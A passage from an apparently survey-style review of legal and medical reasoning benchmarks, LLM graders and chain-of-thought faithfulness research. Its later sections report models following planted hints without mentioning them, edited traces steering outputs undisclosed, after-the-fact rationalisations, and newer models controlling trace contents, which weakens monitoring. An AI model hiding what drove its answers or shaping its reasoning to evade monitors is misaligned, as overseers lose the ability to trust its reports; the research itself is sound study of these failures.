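Sadowski and Chudziak emphasize the role of the program that combines the model's judgments. When the model combined them itself, average F1 fell to 70.1%, below the score from solved examples. The largest drop, about 20 points, was on clinical trials. But the main condition in the clinical trial rule is whether the statement follows from the trial's criteria, which is the same question the task asks. The program therefore had almost nothing to combine, and its main effect was that the model didn't have to answer the question twice. This result is only weak evidence that models combine conditions badly.

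The method failed badly on a fourth task, diagnosing upper respiratory infections from symptoms and patient history, where the program faithfully applied an unsuitable rule. It scored 0.145, compared with 0.979 when the model was shown solved examples. The researchers explain that several illnesses share the same symptoms, so no rule decides the case and a model does better by learning which patterns tend to go with each diagnosis. Matching a new case to familiar ones is a sound method for such a task. However, a score of 0.979 means that the information supplied nearly always pointed to the right label. The failure may therefore be due more to the diagnostic criteria the researchers wrote than to the lack of a workable rule.

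### Choosing the rule before applying it

In these experiments on structured decomposition, people had already chosen the rule. The first task in OpenExempt requires the model to choose, and GPT-5 lost most of its marks there. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) examines this step in Korean law with four-option multiple-choice questions.

Each question in one set of 100 describes a real judgment and a later change in the law. The model must pick the dates of the offence and the trial that would lead to the same outcome. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 60% when the new law had to apply and 5%, far below chance, when the old law did. At its highest setting, it scored 77% and 49%. The gap resembles the preference for new law that Huang and colleagues found in Chinese cases, and here the questions stated the change explicitly.

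In another set, the model must decide whether the statutes supplied are enough to answer a client's question and, if not, identify which one is missing. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 97% when nothing was missing and 65% when only some of the necessary statutes were present. With minimal effort, it scored 72% on the incomplete sets, so more reasoning did not help. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model filled the gap from memory and treated the supplied statutes as sufficient. All 279 questions in this set come from 22 consultations, so a few unusual cases could explain the seven-point difference.

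The Korean benchmark therefore tests whether a model can choose the right rule, but not whether it can then apply that rule to the same client's facts. This means it cannot show how often a wrong choice spoils an otherwise sound answer. *BenGER* (2026), a German benchmark that includes written solutions to legal problems, offers some evidence of this. A common failure among open-weight models was following the proper method but arguing from the wrong provisions.

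## Grading the written legal reasoning

Some open-weight models in *BenGER* followed the German method but argued from the wrong provisions. Such a model could still reach the right result, and a test that graded only results would then give it full marks. Some researchers therefore grade the argument as well as the answer. Like a law examiner, they check whether the text raises the right issues, states the governing rule and applies it to the facts. These checks don't show whether the argument led the model to its answer, but a lawyer who has to sign the document needs a sound argument either way.

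### Right answers without the governing statute

The easiest part of a legal argument to check is the statute it cites. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four models 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exams and told them to reason step by step. Each question has a known answer and governing provision. The prompt did not mention citations, but the models usually included some, so a program could check the answer and the statute in the same response. It counted a response as citing the governing provision if that provision appeared anywhere in the response. The table shows the results for criminal law as percentages of responses.

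| Model | Right answer, provision cited | Right answer, not cited | Wrong answer, provision cited | Wrong answer, not cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

Between 24.0% and 42.4% of responses were correct but did not cite the governing provision, and between 15.2% and 21.7% cited it but were wrong. In civil law, these ranges were 32.7% to 63.1% and 2.7% to 12.1%, respectively.

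In criminal law, the models were also no more likely to answer correctly when they cited the right provision. Llama was right 46% of the time whether or not it cited the provision. Qwen was right 68% of the time when it did and 70% when it did not, and Gemma was right 59% and 67% of the time, respectively. One explanation is that the models do not use the citations to choose an answer. Another is that an exam question about theft, for example, makes the theft article obvious but tests a finer point, so citing the article does not settle which option is right. Comparing Liao's five runs of each question would help decide between the two.

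The results of a small change to the prompt support the first explanation, at least in civil law. Liao added a sentence allowing the model to reason without an article number if it was unsure of the number. In three of the models, the share of responses citing an article fell from 71–90% to about 5%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen's citation rate fell from 96% to 57%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Most responses that no longer named an article still referred to "the relevant provisions" or something similar. GPT-4o-mini had expressed uncertainty about the text of every civil provision Liao asked it to recite, yet it cited article numbers in 90% of its ordinary answers.

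A model may have learned a rule without learning its article number, just as a lawyer may remember what the law says about a disputed inheritance but forget which article contains it. When asked to name up to three provisions that governed a set of facts, three of the four models found the right one for only 5% to 7% of the civil questions. On one civil-law question, Gemma chose the right answer in all five runs without ever citing the governing Article 1146, and it cited a different set of other articles each time. This pattern is good evidence that Gemma made up its references, but weaker evidence that it had not learned the rule.

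Liao also matched citations strictly, accepting only the provision most directly applicable to the correct option. A response that relied on a related and legally sound provision counted as a miss, as did one that cited nothing. Responses that were right but cited only other provisions made up 18% to 41% of the total, depending on the model and subject. The multiple-choice format also lets a model eliminate options without finding the rule. All four models are small or old, and stronger models probably cite far better, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on Thai law.

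### The issues a court had to decide

A statute number is only one part of a legal argument. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) built LEGIT, a dataset for checking the rest against what a court decided. They used a language model to convert 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments into trees of issues. In one case, a dead man's beneficiaries sue an insurer. The main issue is whether the insurer must pay, which depends on whether the death was an insured accident. That depends on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external. Each point in the tree records what the parties argued and what the court concluded.

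The model being tested receives the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. Its score out of 10 is

- score = 5*f* + (2*c* + 3*k*) / *N*

where *f* is 1 if the order is right and 0 otherwise, *N* is the number of issues below the main one, *c* is how many of them the explanation raises, and *k* is how many it both raises and decides as the court did. Suppose there are four such issues. A response that raises all of them, decides three correctly and gets the order wrong scores 4.25. One that gives the right order with no reasoning at all scores 5. The best of the 12 models, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71, but the separate scores for coverage and correctness say more about reasoning than the total does.

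Two models failed the insurance case in different ways. OpenAI's o3 went through the three conditions but wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the man had choked. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small Korean model, never listed the conditions and so analysed the wrong things. Across the test cases, models were much less likely to decide an issue correctly if they had missed all of its sub-issues or decided one of them wrongly. We would expect this if mistakes on sub-issues led to mistakes on the issues above them, but it does not prove that they do, because harder cases may cause both.

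Lee and colleagues then tried two ways to improve a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The first was retrieval, which added ten statutes or precedents found by keyword search. It raised the model's score by about 0.4 points, with gains in all three parts of the score, even though the search found only about 4% of the authorities the courts had cited. Some of the other documents it found were probably just as useful, since the researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stood for the same proposition. They also suggest that legal text of any kind may prompt a model to reason more like a lawyer. It might equally prompt the model to sound more like one, and another language model, not a lawyer, graded these responses.

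Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, had a different effect. With the LEGIT score as the reward, Gemma's average rose from 4.02 to 4.77. The model decided more orders and issues correctly but raised fewer issues, which is surprising because the formula never deducts points for raising one. Lee and colleagues think the model learned to avoid subtle issues that might lead it to the wrong overall conclusion. Rewarding only the correct order raised the average to just 4.31 and produced fewer correct orders than rewarding the LEGIT score did. Each result comes from a single training run.

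### Arguing for the side that lost

Appeals are often close enough that competent lawyers can argue either side. In *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) removed the court's reasoning from 50 U.S. appellate opinions and had AI agents with access to online sources write an analysis supporting a given side. Lawyers and paralegals scored the results from 0 to 4 on three points: whether the cited cases were relevant, whether the analysis identified the conditions those cases set, and whether its arguments showed that the facts met them.

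The researchers report that more than 60% of outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. Those rates appear to include any output with even one such flaw, and outputs often ran to thousands of words. When GPT-4o Deep Research, an OpenAI research agent, argued for the winning side, only 21% of its analyses got full marks for validity, but another 67% got a 3, the scoring guide's mark for mostly valid arguments with minor gaps. The table shows its average scores.

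| Task | Relevant citations | Conditions identified | Valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning side, all facts | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Winning side, most important fact removed | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Winning side, least important fact removed | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Losing side, all facts | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues conclude that agents find it significantly harder to argue for the losing side, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. They list 50 analyses for each side, but the published averages and percentages fit 24 analyses for the winning side and 12 for the losing side. Two of the 12 apparently scored zero on all three criteria, which the scoring guide requires when an analysis cites no cases. Without those two, the losing-side averages would be 2.90, 2.60 and 2.70, and each gap between the two sides would shrink by more than half.

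The remaining gap could have causes other than poor reasoning. The side that lost on appeal often had less law in its favour, so a good lawyer might also score lower when arguing for it. The court's argument for the winner was also available online, although the instructions forbade citing it. Scoring the losing party's real brief the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the weakness of the case.

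Removing facts was meant to test whether the agent understood why the court ruled as it did. If the agent understood, removing the decisive fact should lower its scores much more than removing a trivial one. But the scores for valid arguments fell by almost the same amount in both cases, to 2.65 and 2.69. Most of the drop therefore probably came from something the two tasks shared, such as the instruction to avoid reusing the court's method.

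Individual mistakes are more revealing. In *Visser v. Auto Alley*, o3 discussed whether a judgment the parties had agreed to was enforceable, although the court had noted that such judgments cannot be appealed, so the question was not properly before it. The discussion would look competent to anyone who did not know that rule. In another case, GPT-4o correctly stated that South Dakota law treats two kinds of serious misconduct as the same but cited no authority for it, the reverse of the confident misnumbering in Liao's experiment. The reviewers found the agents' writing so consistently coherent that the researchers left coherence out of the scoring.

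### Spotting the issue and stating the rule

All of those agents date from 2025 or earlier. Results for models from late 2026 come from micro1's *LegalReasonBench*. micro1 supplies expert-made data for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps that such data could fill. Practising lawyers wrote 50 legal matters, each with a file of documents and two to five assignments, such as a memorandum followed by a court brief. They also wrote 2,236 criteria for marking the answers. A panel of language models sorted the criteria by the steps of IRAC, and another panel marked the answers. The table gives the percentage of available points that each model earned on three of the steps.

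| Model | Issue | Rule | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74 | 57 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 56 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 52 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64 | 51 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63 | 44 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52 | 35 | 31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 47 | 43 |

All eight models did better at spotting issues than at stating or applying the rule. The gap between spotting issues and applying the rule is statistically clear for six models, and the gap between spotting issues and stating the rule is clear for four. The margins of error are wide because only 7% of the criteria concern issues. For the strongest models, applying the rule was no harder than stating it. micro1 has since added newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its analysis covers only these eight.

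Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a document can earn credit for an issue by mentioning it but has to state a rule correctly to earn credit for it. Human lawyers might show the same pattern, but micro1 reports no human scores. No model satisfied every criterion in any matter, but this is weak evidence because a matter has about 45 criteria on average and missing one fails it.

Models scored much lower when they had to find the law themselves. The file supplied the governing law in 28 of the matters, and the model had to research it online in the other 22. In the research group, scores were 26 to 38 points lower for stating the rule and 11 to 25 points lower for applying it. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the rule correctly about four times in five when it was in the file and two times in five when it was not. The two groups contain different matters, so some of the difference may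 be due to difficulty. But micro1 examined 64 failures in the research group and found that in most of them the governing authority never appeared in the model's work. In about a fifth, the model found the authority and stated it correctly but misapplied it. Searching more did not help. GPT-6 Astra averaged 116 web calls per matter and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 17, but their overall scores were almost the same.

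Some criteria deducted points for errors in what a model wrote, rather than for omissions, and one of these errors comes close to surface matching. In a matter about jury instructions, models received all the relevant cases. Appeal courts often review a trial judge's choice of instructions for abuse of discretion, which means they defer to the judge unless the choice was unreasonable. For this ruling, the supplied law required *de novo* review, in which the appeal court decides the point afresh, but models applied the more familiar standard. Failed research or ignorance of the law doesn't explain this error, since the right rule was in the file, though micro1 does not report how many models made it.

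The highest-scoring models also made more of these mistakes. The three leaders triggered about one in four of the possible penalties, compared with about one in eight for GPT-6 Astra. micro1 sees a gap between covering the possible arguments and selecting the ones that apply. The leaders also wrote far more. The median document was about 10,600 words for Gemini 4 Argon and about 5,800 for GPT-6 Astra, so Gemini 4 Argon had more chances to make both correct and incorrect claims.

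### Can a language model grade legal reasoning?

Language models assign the LEGIT and LegalReasonBench scores. If a grader gives credit for a passage because it sounds like the right legal argument, the grader is also surface matching, and its scores won't reveal surface matching in the answers.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this. Two groups of Korean lawyers independently marked 44 responses, covering 300 issues, and their total scores agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The lawyers' agreement with the GPT and Gemini graders was 0.62 to 0.74, but their agreement with the small open model Gemma 3 4B was only 0.20. Since half of each total depends on whether the final order was right, which is fairly easy to check, these figures may overstate how well the graders judge the individual issues.

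When a Gemini grader and the lawyers disagreed, the grader was usually more generous. Lee and colleagues explain that it treated similar legal concepts as if they were the same. The instructions should have had the opposite effect, since the lawyers were told to be lenient about whether a response had raised an issue, while the model was told to be very strict about legal terms such as ownership and possession.

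A more worrying mismatch comes from the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models under the same rules as the human candidates. All three failed the written part, which required them to draft a judgment. *SoK*, a review of automatic legal grading by Nagl (2026), reports that a model grader with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37, because each contained an error serious enough to fail it. Karp and colleagues list incorrect citations and weak argument among the models' main faults. Three judgments are a tiny sample, but the large difference suggests that a grader using a checklist can miss an error that an examiner would fail, because a judgment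 may satisfy most items on the list and still get the decisive point wrong.

Human graders are an imperfect standard too. Nagl cites an experiment in which 15 or 16 markers graded the same German practice exams without a point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Other studies in the review found that human marks for essays rise with length and legal jargon. A model grader trained or tuned to agree with people could therefore learn to reward legal style.

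*BenGER* includes some of the most direct checks of a model's grading. Its main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, marked 45 German case solutions that three people had each marked without knowing who wrote them. The model's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average human mark, and its agreement with the people on which solutions passed was moderate (kappa 0.60, where 0 is chance). On average it was as strict as they were. It was off by 2.7 grade points on a typical solution, which is a lot when 4 points out of 18 is a pass, but the people disagreed with one another by more than that.

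The researchers also checked whether the grader favoured solutions that shared wording with the reference answer. It gave such solutions slightly less credit than the human markers did. It also did not reward length alone. Many solutions by the strongest models ran to more than 2,000 words but got no more than half marks for applying the law to the facts and for treating the main problems in depth. These checks make it less likely that the grader merely rewarded text for sounding legal, although they cover only one grader and one style of exam.

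A further test measured whether GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human marker. For each of five people, it compared how closely that person and the model agreed with the other markers, with an allowance in the model's favour. The model did well enough to replace three of the five on solutions written by people, but none on solutions written by language models. All five of the other graders tested also did worse on model-written solutions. These figures are very uncertain because only 15 of the 45 solutions came from models, but the weakness matters because a benchmark uses its grader almost entirely on such text.

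LegalReasonBench provides less evidence that its graders are reliable. Three models vote on every criterion, and they are unanimous on about 78% of them. micro1 also reports that each model agrees with the majority more than nine times in ten, but this follows from the first figure. When the three split, two are in the majority, so the average agreement is 78% plus two thirds of the remaining 22%, or about 93%. The company found no sign that any grader favoured its own maker's models, and it found that using any one grader alone would change a model's overall score by at most about six points. It reports no comparison between the graders and lawyers, so a mistake that all three graders make would go unnoticed.

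It did test the effect of length. Within the same assignment, a document twice as long scored about three points higher on average, almost entirely because it met more criteria. For Gemini 4 Argon the gain was 18 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower when they wrote more. Removing the word limits from court documents made them 19% longer and changed scores by less than a point. Padding alone therefore does not seem to raise scores much, though a grader that too readily credits a text with covering a point would still favour models that mention everything.

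Specific marking instructions usually help. In a study that Nagl reviews, open models graded German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or marking scheme, and their marks were almost unrelated to the human ones. In another study, providing both documents together brought GPT-5 much closer to the human markers but made GPT-5.1 less accurate. Even lawyers can find a checklist hard to use well. Practising attorneys marked answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. Their checklist scores barely matched the intended order, but their choices between pairs of answers matched it almost perfectly. The better answers were better in every respect, including presentation, so comparing pairs may have been unusually easy.

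Nagl proposes testing graders as researchers test models, with some changes that should affect the result and some that should not. Padding an answer, paraphrasing it without changing the legal content, or adding an invented authority or an instruction to the grader should not raise its mark. Removing the decisive reason should lower the mark, and a defensible argument should not lose marks for differing from the reference solution. Nagl found no tests of whether automatic graders of legal answers credit such alternative arguments, or whether they penalise a single early mistake again in every step that depends on it.

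## Whether a reasoning trace shows how the answer was reached

Grading a written argument cannot show whether the argument led the model to its answer. Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, which seems to offer a way to check. A trace is faithful if it states the considerations that determined the answer. If traces were always faithful, anyone could detect surface matching by reading them.

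### The trace, the summary and the later explanation

Suppose a model correctly answers that Alice, the widow in the tax example, owes $6,403. Someone who wants to know how it got there might see any of three texts:

- Native trace: the text the model wrote before answering. A model chooses each word in light of the text so far, so the trace can affect the answer.
- Summary: a shorter version of the trace. It may leave out that the model first tried the rates for unmarried people.
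- Later explanation: what the model writes if someone asks afterwards why Alice pays the lower rates. It cannot have affected the answer, which already existed.

The companies behind the leading models do not give customers the native trace. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, explains that customers can get only a summary written by a different model. Newer Claude models leave out the summary unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI offers an optional summary for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, which Google has kept for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

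Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for withholding traces. Rivals could train their own models on them, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. A few outsiders get access. For example, several developers agreed on terms for sharing native traces with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and shared them.

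Independent researchers often test open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, because anyone can read their native traces. A lawyer using a leading commercial model sees at most a summary of the trace. If the summary omits one of a rule's conditions, the trace may still have included it.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers give the model a reason for choosing a particular answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions that reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They ask the same question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

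Anthropic's 2025 study of such hints, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint in only 11.8% of those cases. The two studies used different models, so the rates are not directly comparable. Young also counted a model as following a hint if it chose the suggested option over the correct one, which would include cases where the model would have made the same mistake without the hint.

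Young's comparison of traces with answers is more useful. More than half the time, the answer alone did not reveal the hint's influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases. When the hint offered the answer in an unethical way, models mentioned it only in the trace in 62.7% of cases.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) ran a similar test on medical questions. When the hint pointed to the right answer, all three models scored 99% or 100%. From the scores alone, this would look like excellent medical knowledge. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

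| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint | 80% | 74% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 69 | 65 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint | 51% | Almost never | Almost never |

These are closed models, so the last row probably describes their visible explanations and not their native traces.

In a legal variant, Sadhu and colleagues added to the facts of human rights cases a fake "registry note" that told the model to find a violation. Five small models gave the instructed verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but the note changed only 18.5% to 41.4% of those verdicts. The rest would have been the same without it. Llama 3 8B gave the instructed verdict most often, yet its verdicts changed least. Any test of whether a trace mentions an influence should therefore count only the verdicts that changed.

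A trace can also be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. Suppose a colleague suggests thyroid disease to a doctor, who checks the thyroid tests first, finds them abnormal and writes up only the tests. The notes omit why the doctor looked there first, but the tests did support the diagnosis. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes investigating such cases by restarting the model many times from different points in a trace and tracking how its answers shift. An abrupt shift would point to one faulty step, and a gradual shift to a slight bias in many steps.

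### Cutting and editing the trace

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the reasons it writes down by stopping the trace partway and asking for the answer, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises experiments from 2023 in which models often reached the correct answer despite these changes.

If a model answers $6,403 after only the first line of its working on Alice's tax, it did not need the other lines. An inserted mistake is harder to interpret. If researchers change the 28% rate to 82% and the model still answers $6,403, it may have ignored its working, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the model relies on its working. The equation-solving model that wrote out every line lost more accuracy when researchers disturbed those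 lines, which is evidence of faithfulness.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways a trace can be unfaithful, and argue that no single test catches them all. First, the trace may justify an answer the model had already reached. Planted hints can reveal this. Second, writing the trace may help the model compute while the words describe something else. Researchers can detect this by cutting or editing the trace. Third, the trace's exact wording may carry information that a reader would not notice. To test for this, researchers reword the trace without changing its meaning and check whether accuracy falls. No leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests.

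*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether editing a trace changes a model's output and whether the model discloses the influence. In one example, the researchers inserted a passage about avoiding any mention of Einstein out of hatred for humans. The researchers found that such passages affected what the models wrote, but the models did not acknowledge it. A native trace can therefore determine an answer even when the model's account of that answer is false.

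### Asking opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting or editing anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river.

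Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, often with the sound argument that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts. One of those responses included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

The researchers collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all three of these conditions:

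- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- the model leaned towards yes or no by at least five points on that type of question
- the question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean

Among these models, all of them old, the rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.14%.

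Some of these pairs may reflect inconsistent memory. If the order of the names affects which release date a model recalls for a film, the model may reason faithfully from a different date each time. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, only the stated facts changed in a median of 52% of those pairs. In a median of 18%, the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, which faulty recall cannot explain. These pairs are the best evidence that models sometimes find an argument to fit the answer.

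The insurance test with nine wordings also asked opposite questions, but the models it tested wrote no reasoning to compare. In law, the method works only for questions with a clear answer.

### Problems that need written steps

The main argument for trusting traces is that some problems are too hard to solve without them. Few people can multiply two long numbers in their heads, so their written working usually shows how they did it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the same is true of language models. On an easy question, a trace may justify an answer the model already has, but on a hard one the model must do part of the computation in the trace, which makes the trace informative. If so, traces are more informative on hard legal problems than on easy ones. The precedent tasks may be hard enough for this to apply, since Qwen3 did far better on them when it wrote a trace.

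Hint tests are weak evidence against this argument. In Anthropic's 2025 study, the models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but a hint lets a model skip the difficult work, so the trace is no longer necessary to reach the answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument more directly. They chose problems on which a model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time without a trace. They then removed one fact from the prompt and measured the effect on accuracy:

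- minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 50 of 100 attempts when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40 when it does not. Then at least 10 of the 50 correct answers depended on sex. If only one of the 50 traces mentions sex as a reason, the traces leave out most of its influence.

On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. The models could not reach these answers without a trace, so they could not have settled on them beforehand. Someone checking the traces for the influence of sex would have missed it. The omission does not make the diagnosis wrong, because using a patient's sex can be medically sound.

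Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out a trace to reach an answer without needing to write out every consideration behind it. For example, it might have to write out the arithmetic for Alice's tax but choose the rates for unmarried people in a single unwritten step. The trace would then reliably record the multiplication but omit the legal mistake of choosing those rates. The researchers expect traces to be informative about considerations that take many consecutive steps to work through. The earlier experiments that support Emmons and colleagues probably involved considerations of this kind.

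More capable models may also need traces for fewer problems. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without a trace and is better than its predecessors at controlling what its traces contain. According to Davies and Bearman, Google finds Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of past models, though still legible, while Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving. Each company uses its own tests, so these reports do not show which model's traces are the most faithful.

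### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text, which do not depend on what it writes about itself. An early attempt in law, by Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh in 2024, gave discouraging results for models trained to predict outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, and compared the estimates with the reasons in the court's rulings. The correlations were all below 0.1. Removing information about a chosen legal concept from a model's internal numbers, a technique called concept erasure, also barely affected performance.

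This suggests that the models predicted outcomes without relying on the legal concepts, although an attribution method can be wrong about what a model used. The models were classifiers that wrote no reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about today's models.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had therefore used an intermediate step that it didn't write down, so an answer without written reasoning isn't necessarily surface matching. Researchers could run a similar test in law by replacing the activity for "surviving spouse" with activity for "unmarried" and checking whether the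 model's answer for Alice's tax rises to $8,327.

Internal evidence can also suggest when a model settled on an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect a model's lean towards yes or no before it began to reason. Sadhu and colleagues estimated the verdict a model was heading for at the end of each sentence. In the human rights cases, the verdict never settled before the model named the article in question. But the method could hardly have detected an earlier decision, because the prompt required the models to name the article, they usually did so in their first sentence, and the measurements began only at the end of that sentence.

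It is not yet clear how much interpretability tools add to reading the trace. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a detector that puts a model's internal states into words. On two benchmarks, the detector identified unfaithful traces better than every method it was compared with. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed too. It found that, for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

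### Reading a legal trace

A correct rule in a trace shows that the model can produce the rule, but not that it used the rule to reach its verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues told models to name the authority behind each verdict, the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the model and the test. But on questions about confidentiality agreements, asking about a different clause changed only 43.3% to 50.0% of verdicts. For the 12 agreements where the two questions had different correct answers, the models changed their verdicts in 50.0% to 66.7% of cases.

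Ordinary mistakes could explain nearly all of the missing changes. If a model answers each of two yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

- chance that the two verdicts differ = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The models' accuracy on these agreements was 57.7% to 76.7%, and at that accuracy 51% to 64% of verdicts would be expected to change. The experiment therefore shows that a model can name the right clause and still reach the wrong verdict, but it does not show that the models ignored the clause. A model may also use a rule without repeating it. In U.S. Supreme Court cases, Llama 3.3 70B changed 76.7% of its verdicts when asked about a different area of law, but it named the area again after settling on a verdict only 10.0% of the time. A missing article number does not show that a model lacked the rule either, since Liao's models dropped most article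 numbers with little effect on accuracy.

A condition missing from the trace is a good reason to distrust the argument. If a trace about Amy's testimony leaves out what the remark is meant to prove, it does not support the conclusion that the remark is hearsay. The omission is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer, because the model may have missed the condition, as GPT-OSS 120B seems to have missed a link between two precedents, or used it without writing it down. A lawyer can investigate by changing what the remark is meant to prove, as in the two versions of the brake case.

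A reasoning trace can end in a correct answer without justifying it. Arcuschin and colleagues checked correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition, for illogical steps that the model did not acknowledge. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation has a solution. It tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. The trace contained no such examination. When given the same step in a separate conversation, the model recognised it as invalid.

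Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary ones. In a legal trace, the equivalent would be to list three conditions, check one and state the result. The reader can conclude that the other two still need checking, but can't conclude that the model guessed. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly argue that traces are more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

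The length of a reasoning trace shows very little about whether it is faithful. Across the opposite questions, the correlation between length and unfaithfulness was 0.009, practically zero, and token counts on the precedent tasks did not separate long thinking from hard problems either. Allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,024 made it slightly less faithful. With the 1,024-token limit, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer on 27.1% of questions, often because the model said it lacked the information. With the 64,000-token limit, that fell to 6.5%, and on some of the questions it had not clearly answered under the smaller limit, the model made up reasons for a yes or a no. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked like the most faithful model because it had two unfaithful pairs, but that low count partly reflects its willingness to say that it did not know.

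## Medicine and fire safety

Language models score very highly on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Researchers have studied what such scores mean using the same kinds of test as in law, but the results are harder to interpret because doctors often have no rule that decides a diagnosis.

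### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 exam questions from MedQA and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions and confirmed that this new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first.

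| Model | Right, original | Right, altered | Fall in percentage points |
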